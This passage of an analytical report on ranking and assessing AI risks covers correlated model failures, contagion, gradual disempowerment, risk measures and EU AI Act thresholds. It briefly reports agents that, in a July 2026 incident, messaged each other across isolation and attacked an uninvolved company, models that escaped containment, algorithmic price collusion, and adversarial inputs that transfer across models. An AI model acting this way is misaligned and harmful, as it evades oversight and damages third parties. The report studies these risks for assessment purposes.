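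Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Two models from the same company agreed more often, but so did two accurate models from different companies. If two competing employers each buy the best model from a different company, their models may differ less than the brand names suggest.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, firms with the same vacancy each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with random ranking.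 Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Sixty people were competing for 30 jobs, so half of them went without a job however the firms ranked them. Those who did find work were more likely to get a firm they liked if all firms used the same model, because the highly ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to more firms helped less when firms shared a model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then only about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

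Research on newer models mostly supports the finding about capability. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Whether they came from the same company made no detectable difference. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the result is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. Kim and colleagues compared many more pairs and did find an effect of the company.

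Ross and colleagues also give a formula for how much variety can help. If *N* models each have errors with variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the average correlation between them, then

variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second does not depend on *N*. If the models' errors were uncorrelated, they would almost completely cancel in a large enough group. In their data, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of that variance.

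*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates a similar effect in dollars. In its model, a single AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) needs $2,245 in reserve to cover its recoverable losses at a 99% level of confidence. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153. If the agents share a base model, each needs about five times that, or roughly a third of what a lone agent needs. Pooling still helps, but a firm that assumed independence would hold only about a fifth of the reserve it needs. These figures are calculated and don't come from observed losses.

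Some kinds of variety among models may reduce shared failures more than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that are popular across models. They measured shared patterns in each pair's written answers by compressing them together, since texts with more patterns in common compress to a smaller size. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in what the answers meant had little association with agreement in the same comparison. The link between similar patterns and shared errors is fairly weak overall, and even the least similar pairs agreed more than expected by chance. It is too early to choose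 a hospital's backup model this way, but outside assessors could try the method because it does not require access to a model's internals.

Some estimates of the correlation between models' errors are probably too high. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that they act almost as a single forecaster. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The models may well share biases, but the 0.77 correlation does not show how much.

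### When one failure causes the next

In contagion, a failure causes others. A hospital whose system fails sends its patients to a neighbour, and the neighbour becomes overloaded in turn. Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure then leads to *R* more, each of those leads to *R* more, and the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*), as long as *R* is below 1.

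If *R* is 0.5, the expected total is two failures. If it is 0.9, the expected total is ten. At 1, each failure causes one more on average, and the expected total is no longer finite. Above 1, failures tend to multiply. The chain may still end by chance, but it may also continue until no vulnerable systems remain or somebody stops it.

When *R* is close to 1, a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the expected number of failures. If assessors estimate 0.9 but the true value is 0.95, they will expect 10 failures when they should expect 20. The same error of 0.05 at 0.5 changes the total only from 2 to about 2.2. Lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 also halves the expected total, so a modest safeguard may help a lot in a tightly connected system.

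*R* also depends on more than the system that fails first. The collapse of Continental Illinois could have directly caused no failures or 27, depending on how much its creditors lost. The formula also assumes that *R* stays constant, but *R* falls when operators disconnect their systems and may rise if the first failures exhaust repair crews.

Shared dependence can raise *R*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others to the extent that the models were similar in structure. If a misleading message gets past one company's agent, it is more likely to get past a supplier's agent that runs on the same model.

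Agents that respond to one another can also cause harm without any of them malfunctioning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists seven risk factors for groups of agents, including network effects and destabilising dynamics. In one of its examples, from 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one program always sets its price slightly below the other's, and the other always sets its price 25% above the first's. Each round then multiplies the prices by almost 1.25, and nothing in the rules brings them down again. The high price was harmless because nobody had to buy the book.

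Their example from the German fuel market was more costly. Petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. A test of one algorithm on its own would have shown it setting prices sensibly. Hammond and colleagues add that most research on collusion between AI systems is still speculative or uses very simple settings, so the German case is little help in predicting how common the problem will be among language models.

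The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved much more capable systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described it at the time as the work of one agent running on two OpenAI models. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They got into the systems of a company that had no part in the test.

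The totals do not show how many agents joined because another agent had contacted them, so they do not establish that this was an outbreak with *R* above 1. The agents ran on the same models, so many might have done the same thing without any messages. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would have to compare agents that received messages with similar agents that did not. Under either explanation, an evaluation that runs one agent at a time could have missed behaviour that involved hundreds.

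### Harm that builds up without a decisive event

Correlated failure and contagion usually cause harm at an identifiable time. Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that an existential catastrophe may instead develop gradually. She calls this accumulative risk. Smaller harms, usually seen as ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold. They weaken economic and political institutions, so that a society may collapse in a crisis it would once have survived. She contrasts this with the usual view, which she calls decisive risk, in which the catastrophe happens at one moment, for example when a very powerful AI system seizes control.

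This argument depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. Suppose AI adds one unit of damage to public institutions each year, and society repairs a fixed share of the existing damage. The damage levels off at five units if society repairs 20% a year, but rises towards 20 units if it repairs 5%. If the critical threshold is ten units, only the society that repairs 5% crosses it, in the fourteenth year, after thirteen years without a dramatic event. Part of Kasirzadeh's concern is that the damage also reduces the capacity for repair, in which case even a society that starts out repairing 20% might cross the threshold.

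Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes able to do more of this work, competition pushes institutions to use it in place of people.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and voting or consumer choice may not make up for the loss.
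4. The effects reinforce one another. A company that earns its money without workers can use that money to influence politics, for instance.
5. In the end people cannot regain their influence, although nobody set out to take it from them.

The second step has some support in ordinary economics, since a firm that refuses a cheaper method may lose business to one that adopts it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier version of the idea, in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because it is faster. The last step is much harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence and also permanently lose any realistic way of restoring it. A parliament might go on voting after that without being able to change anything important. But a country that has handed a great deal to AI and can still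 take it back is not permanently disempowered.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both arguments and notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), question how quickly that progress will change society. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) summarises them as arguing that AI will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with institutions and regulation limiting its pace. That would give people time to notice problems and adjust.

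In the calculation above, slow adoption reduces the damage added each year, and adjustment increases the share repaired. Slow adoption alone is not enough, because the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only that AI keep replacing people in roles that give them influence, even if it does so slowly. The reply succeeds if institutions use the extra time to adjust, and if AI does not weaken the courts, newspapers and elections they would use to correct mistakes.

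Individuals have taken up AI faster than older technologies would lead us to expect, but there is much less evidence that institutions have stopped needing people. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in these figures, and an employee who uses a chatbot has not been replaced by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that there were no visible effects on the economy as a whole. Firms may be slow to integrate AI, or the gains may come later, once firms have reorganised.

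*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses individual users' real conversations with AI assistants. It describes people who treated the assistant as an authority, or who seemed to follow its scripts word for word in personal decisions that depended on their own values. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for reasons that remain unclear. This is a worrying sign about personal judgement, but it falls far short of showing that people are losing influence over governments and markets.

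Spiro looked for a similar effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. After the launch of ChatGPT, forecasts moved towards what the models predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had much experience with the technology. Skilled forecasters are also probably among the last people to defer to a chatbot.

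The European Union has adapted to AI, but slowly. It passed the AI Act in 2024, the duties on model providers began to apply in 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. Soares reports that the Commission had proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions respond, but a delay of two or three years is acceptable only if harm builds up more slowly than that. Nobody has yet measured how fast it does, and records of AI incidents are a poor guide because accumulating harm produces few incidents to record.

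### When a second model helps and when it adds a weak point

A second model reduces risk most clearly when either model can do the job alone. If each has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If the second also fails in half of the cases where the first does, that chance rises to 0.5%. The backup still halves the risk, but the chance that both fail is fifty times higher than if their failures were independent.

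How much AI systems' failures overlap depends on the kind of failure. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup protects well against an outage, since another company's servers will probably keep running, but less well against wrong answers, since different models can make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models' errors were independent.

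Using more models increases the risk when a failure in any one of them is enough to cause the harm. If a hospital gives ten models access to the same patient records, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of a leak that year is almost 10%. One well-protected model would be safer. The same applies if one model reads a scan, another writes the report and a third books the treatment, because the process can fail at any step.

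Using a variety of models can also mean accepting a worse one. Suppose half of the 100 hospitals switch to an alternative that fails independently but has a 3% chance of failing each year. The expected number of hospital failures doubles from one to two, while the chance that all 100 fail together falls from 1% to 0.03%. A regulator who mainly fears losing every emergency department at once might accept this, but one who wants to minimise the total number of failures should not. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers did best with the newest models because these were more accurate, even though they were also more correlated.

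Giving AI models different sources of information can sometimes do more to prevent shared errors than using models from different developers. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Prices moved closer to the asset's true value, so agreement between the models was useful. Then they gave every model the same commentary, with the false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary misled all three models they tested, so mixing them would probably not have helped much. It also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the models follow bad instructions. Even so, a trader with an independent source of information would have had a reason to disagree.

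Variety among models reduces contagion if the weakness that spreads affects only some of them. If a misleading message works on half of the connected systems instead of all of them, *R* might fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total from ten failures to fewer than two. The gain disappears if the extra models add enough connections to push *R* back up. Variety helps least against accumulating harm, because someone who lets an AI assistant make her decisions gives up just as much of her own judgement whichever company built it.

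## What "greatest potential for harm" can mean

Assessors who know how harm from AI systems could spread still have to decide which system to examine first. Laws and company policies try to pick out the systems with the greatest potential for harm, but that could mean the largest harm a system might cause, the harm to expect on average, or the harm an assessment could prevent. The system to assess first can depend on which meaning is used.

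### Seven ways to rank three systems

Suppose assessors have time to examine one of three hypothetical systems this year:

- System A is a hiring tool with a 90% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm.
- System B sorts emergency patients in many hospitals and has a 1% chance of causing 50,000 units.
- System C is a general-purpose model that might help someone start a pandemic. It has a 0.01% chance of causing 10 million units.

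Each system causes its harm in full or not at all. Counting lost jobs and lost lives in the same unit requires a judgement about how much each matters.

| Ranking rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Expected harm | 900 | 500 | 1,000 | C |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 million | C |
| Loss at the 99.5% quantile | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0 | B |
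| Expected shortfall at 99.5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | C |
| Marginal expected harm | 900 | 500 | 200 | A |
| Expected harm averted by one assessment | 360 | 400 | 100 | B |

A ranks first by most likely outcome because B and C will probably do no harm. C ranks first by worst case, which leaves out probability. C also ranks first by expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, but only narrowly. If the probability of C causing harm is actually 0.001%, its expected harm falls from 1,000 to 100 and it ranks last.

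Banks and insurers often use a quantile, which they call Value at Risk. The 99.5% quantile is the smallest figure that the loss has at least a 99.5% chance of not exceeding. It is zero for C, which has a 99.99% chance of causing no harm, and 50,000 for B, which has only a 99% chance of causing none. The choice of level changes which system ranks first. At 99%, B's quantile also drops to zero and A ranks first, while above 99.99% C does.

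*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes Value at Risk as the most popular measure of its kind, but notes that it ignores how severe losses in the far tail are. C's quantile would be zero even if C could kill everyone. The measure can also hide the danger from a group of systems. If regulators clear 100 independent systems like C because each has a quantile of zero, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1%, and the 99.5% quantile for the group is 10 million.

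Expected shortfall corrects both faults. As *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains, the quantile gives the smallest loss in the worst cases, while expected shortfall gives the average loss in those cases. For C, the worst 0.5% of cases consists of a 0.01% chance of disaster and a 0.49% chance of no harm, so the average is

0.0001 × 10,000,000 / 0.005 = 200,000.

The exact definition matters when losses jump from nothing to a large figure, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. The shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the quantile doesn't work for C. Because C's quantile is zero, the average covers every possible outcome and comes to only 1,000, which would put B first.

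Ranking by marginal risk changes the order again. If C did not exist, the same person might turn to an older model and have a 0.008% chance of starting a pandemic. C then adds only 0.002 percentage points, or 200 units of expected harm. If nothing would replace A or B, A comes first.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities as combining marginal risk with severity. A capability counts as "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and as "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. The paper criticises the framework because neither level depends on an explicit probability, and because OpenAI models a risk in detail only after deciding to track it. OpenAI therefore relies on rough judgement when it first chooses what to examine.

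The last rule in the table ranks systems by how much expected harm an assessment would remove. Suppose it would remove 40% of the expected harm from A, 80% from B and 10% from C, perhaps because testers can find a triage fault easily but can do little about a determined attacker. B then comes first. But if B takes twice as long to assess, A is the better use of time, because assessing A removes 360 units of expected harm in the time that assessing B removes 200. This rule comes closest to what an assessor is trying to achieve, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires an estimate of the assessment's effect as well as of the harm.

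### Why averages of past losses mislead

Averaging past losses almost never gives a good estimate of expected harm for a system like C. Someone with 100 years of records has a 99% chance of finding no harm in them, and would estimate the average at zero when it is 1,000 a year. If the records contain one disaster, the estimate is 100,000 a year, a hundred times too high.

Losses from real computer failures are less extreme but follow a similar pattern. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang et al., 2022) analysed 4,667 cyberattacks, data leaks and other failures with a known cost. The median loss was about $108,000, but the mean was about $16.8 million, more than the loss in nine events out of ten. The costliest 0.5%, about 23 events, cost roughly as much as all the others combined. Companies are reluctant to report incidents, and the database gave a loss figure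 for only 3.5% of its events, but no plausible correction for these gaps would make the losses look evenly spread.

Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, because the chance of a loss shrinks only slowly as its size grows. In the simplest case, the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). Doubling the size cuts the chance to a quarter if *α* is 2, but only to a half if *α* is 1. In that second case, losses between $1 million and $2 million add as much to the average as losses between $2 million and $4 million, or between $4 million and $8 million, and this continues without limit, so the average is infinite.

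*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimates that cyber losses are mostly of this kind, whatever the business sector or type of incident. No company can lose an infinite amount, so this cannot hold for losses of every size. In practice, the average of past losses jumps with each new extreme loss instead of settling as records accumulate.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) found a way around this problem for wars, where the number of deaths can't exceed the world's population. They estimated the shape of the tail from 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and used that shape and the upper limit to calculate the average. It was at least 1.5 times the average in the historical records, so even 2,000 years of history probably did not include the worst that could happen.

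In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), the same pair studied 2,500 years of epidemics. They found that deaths were extremely heavy-tailed and warned against using expected averages to manage the risk. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) adds that the mean of such a distribution can be so far from ordinary outcomes that people almost never observe it. The shape of the tail can be much more stable than the average, so a researcher may learn more from a few very large losses than from thousands of small ones.

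It is less certain that harm from AI is heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses are growing, and warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control them. In that case, the average of the AI losses recorded so far probably underestimates the true average. Insurers also could not rely on selling more policies to spread the risk, because one loss might exceed all the premiums they had collected.

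### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example by Cox and his co-workers that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is at least a marginal one, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. An AI system that does a little harm to each of its many users could escape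 attention in the same way.

Using the same military matrix, an assessor could reasonably class AI system A as frequent and negligible, B as remote and critical, and C as improbable and catastrophic. All three would be rated medium. If C's probability fell tenfold, it would drop from first to last on expected harm but keep its medium rating. Another assessor might consider 1,000 wrongful rejections marginal rather than negligible, which would raise A's rating to high.

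Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. When the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. A, B and C follow this pattern, which may be common among AI risks. Cox also concluded that the ratings cannot guide spending, because they don't show how much of each risk a precaution would remove.

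Replacing the words with numbers does not solve the problem. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category is five times as high as the one before, but the 2017 edition labelled them 1 to 5. A risk scored 5 was therefore hundreds of times as likely as one scored 1. Krisper objects that such numbers only rank risks, so multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score gives a meaningless result.

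Better design helps people read a risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. In one, replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped participants compare risks noticeably more accurately. People also tended to do slightly better with a matrix than with text alone. But the experiments tested whether people understood the ratings they saw, and clearer labels would not correct inaccurate ratings.

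A recent survey has similar difficulties. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The severity scale ran from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A risk that is certain to score 3 has the same average score as a risk with equal chances of scoring 1 and 5, although only the second could be catastrophic.

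Dangerous AI capabilities and false information had nearly the same average severity score, 3.49 and 3.44, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and false information only 12.8%, assuming no new precautions. The ranking also changed when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th on severity. Some of that gap may come from who was answering, because all the experts answered the question about concern but each rated severity only in areas they knew.

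### The argument for starting with the greatest potential harm

The case for examining the systems with the greatest potential harm first has five premises:

1. Assessors can examine only a few systems closely.
2. Potential harm differs between systems by orders of magnitude.
3. Assessors can predict these differences well enough to act on them.
4. Large harms are harder to reverse than small ones.
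5. Close scrutiny prevents more harm at the top of the ranking than lower down.

Assessment capacity is limited, as the EU's small team shows. This is a reason to rank systems, but it doesn't favor any particular ranking, and it applies only to slow and expensive assessments. If a cheap automated test can find most of the faults in hiring tools, assessors can test those tools and still examine C.

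C's worst case is 10,000 times as bad as A's, but the expected harms of the three systems differ by no more than a factor of two because the larger harms are less likely. The evidence from cyber losses is also weaker than it looks. Some events cost thousands of times more than others, but a single company could suffer a trivial loss one year and a ruinous one the next. The ranking works only if the differences come from something about the systems that assessors can see in advance.

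Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of data records an incident affected and the size of the loss, which is a reason to be cautious about using a system's number of users as a measure of harm. The average loss did vary between business sectors, so losses were partly predictable.

Workplace safety is a more encouraging example. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration once chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random, which let researchers measure the inspections' effect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection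 would help most. It could have done nearly as well by picking the workplaces where the most injuries were expected.

This is good evidence that assessors can sometimes predict harm, and that when they can, the places with the most harm are also good places to prevent it. It may not apply to AI disasters, because workplaces have injuries every year, which give an agency plenty of records to learn from, while a system like C may leave none before a disaster. Still, assessors do not need to rank every system precisely. They can see that a frontier model could do more damage than a spam filter, even if they would find it much harder to rank two frontier models.

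Whether assessing the systems with the greatest potential for harm prevents more harm depends on how well assessment works on them. In the example, an assessment would have to remove more than 40% of C's expected harm, instead of 10%, to prevent more harm than an assessment of B. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much affordable precautions by companies and governments would lower the risks. The experts estimated that these precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, to 12%, and would also greatly reduce the other risks that started high. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a risk that starts high has further to fall. The experts expected a larger proportional reduction in the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers, from 16.6% to 7%.

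A large harm can be harder to reverse because it destroys the means of recovery, as when neighbouring hospitals all fail at once. But size doesn't determine permanence. Technicians could repair the many computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, and even a single wrongful death is permanent. Assessors would do better to ask directly whether a harm is reversible than to infer this from its size.

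The argument is therefore a stronger reason to take a first look at the systems that could do the most damage than to spend most of the available time on them. Whether to spend that much time depends on how much harm the extra time would prevent.

### Harm that is already happening

Ranking systems by their worst case can mean neglecting people whom AI is harming now. If assessors choose C every year for ten years, A will cause about 9,000 units of harm in that time, while there is a 99.9% chance that C would have caused none even if nobody had assessed it. The job applicants whom A rejected would have good reason to complain.

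This objection is strong against ranking by worst case alone. It is weaker against ranking by expected harm, which gives present harm its full weight, and weaker still against ranking by harm averted. If assessors ranked by harm averted and had time for two systems, they would choose B and A and prevent 760 units of harm. Present harms also leave evidence about who suffers and how badly, so assessors can be more confident that their work will help.

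*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats urgency and severity separately. It finds that the greatest current pressures come from crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems. Effects on society build up over time, and catastrophic risks could have severe consequences. It recommends rapid action on urgent problems with fairly local effects, and continued assessment of everything else. That is sensible but leaves open how an agency should divide its staff time. The agency could reserve a fixed share for harms that are already occurring. The share would be somewhat arbitrary, but the public could see it and debate it.

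### Very small probabilities

C leads on expected harm only if its probability is above 0.009%, and the evidence on rare AI disasters is too thin to distinguish that from 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts' estimates broadly match those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is not precise enough for ranking, because an error of that size can move C from first to last.

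People also have an incentive to imagine ever larger disasters. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million, with no better evidence, raises the figure to 8,000.

Treating the probability as zero is also a guess, and certainly too low. A range represents the uncertainty better. Suppose assessors consider 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% equally plausible for C. The average is 0.037%, which raises C's expected harm to 3,700 units, far above that of A or B. But an assessment of C that removes 10% of this harm prevents 370 units, slightly fewer than the 400 prevented by assessing B. In this case assessors could choose B without agreeing on C's probability, though a slightly wider range would reverse the choice.

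Assessors can also require a plausible causal path from the system to the harm before they count a disaster, as OpenAI's framework does. This excludes implausible disasters but does not help assessors rank the rest.

### Who suffers the harm and who ranks it

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and public authorities and the developers of general-purpose models as the most responsible for addressing them. The people who rank the risks are thus mostly not the people who would suffer the harm, and a developer has a commercial reason to prefer a ranking rule that puts its own product last.

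Saeri and colleagues point out that this separation is normal in aviation and medicine, where engineers and regulators protect passengers and patients. But mandatory standards and liability rules give companies in those industries a reason to take care, and comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

Consulting the public could change how assessors weigh harms, which is a question of values on which specialists have no special authority. It would not show whether C's probability is 0.01% or 0.001%. If the public decided that harm to job applicants should count double because applicants cannot avoid the tool, assessing A would avert 720 units of harm instead of 360, and A would rank above B. Assessors should therefore publish their weights as well as the final order.

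### Precaution when harm is irreversible

Some lawyers and policymakers argue that governments should not wait for reliable probabilities before acting when the harm might be permanent, an idea known as the precautionary principle. In a well-known version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

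The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts this weak version as sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He rejects stronger versions, which require caution until someone has shown a technology to be safe. Sunstein (2003) objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because precautions carry risks too. Banning system B might prevent a disaster in hospitals, but patients could die in longer queues, so a principle that forbids both dangers would rule out both banning the system and allowing it.

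In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower principle for irreversible harm. He argues that when regulators know little about how likely or how large a harm is, they should be willing to pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.

An example shows why permanence matters. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring benefits of 100 a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would bring no benefits and do permanent harm of 5,000. A year of tests would reveal whether it is dangerous.

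- Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400.
- Waiting for the tests is worth 0.9 × 900 = 810, because the company gives up a year of benefits but never releases a dangerous model.

If the company could repair the damage at a cost of 500, releasing the model now would be worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 850, and waiting would be the worse choice. Waiting also loses its value if the tests reveal nothing.

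For catastrophic harm, Sunstein supports special precautions against the worst case. The most extreme rule of this kind, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It has some appeal when nobody can assign probabilities. But like ranking by worst case, it can let a remote possibility outweigh any amount of likely harm.

Assessment is a mild precaution. It is much less burdensome than a ban, and it can supply the information that makes waiting worthwhile, so Sunstein's objection has less force against examining C than against prohibiting it. The objection still has some force, because nobody is examining B while specialists examine C.

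## Selecting systems by compute, capability, reach or company size

To rank AI systems by how much harm an assessment would prevent, assessors need to know how likely each harm is and how large the losses would be, which nobody knows for a new model. Laws therefore select systems by things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, test scores, the number of users or the developer's revenue. Each of these is a rough substitute for potential harm and misses some systems that could do serious harm.

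### Two routes to classification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model enters that class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Finding out what a model can do takes testing, so the law also sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability, and the threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology.

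Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. This can happen before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), suggest that developers can usually be sure they will pass the threshold by one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Early notice gives assessors time to prepare but little information about risk, since there is no trained model to test yet.

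Along with the notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

The second route is for models below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of business and end users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

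The panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). It can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes if every seat is filled (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The Commission must then decide what to do, because an alert does not itself classify the model.

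This route is largely untried. The European Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by that meeting, on 23 November, members had contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. They do not appear to have issued an alert by then. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in late November, and no designation seems to have become public by early December.

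### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter to improve the prediction.

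Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

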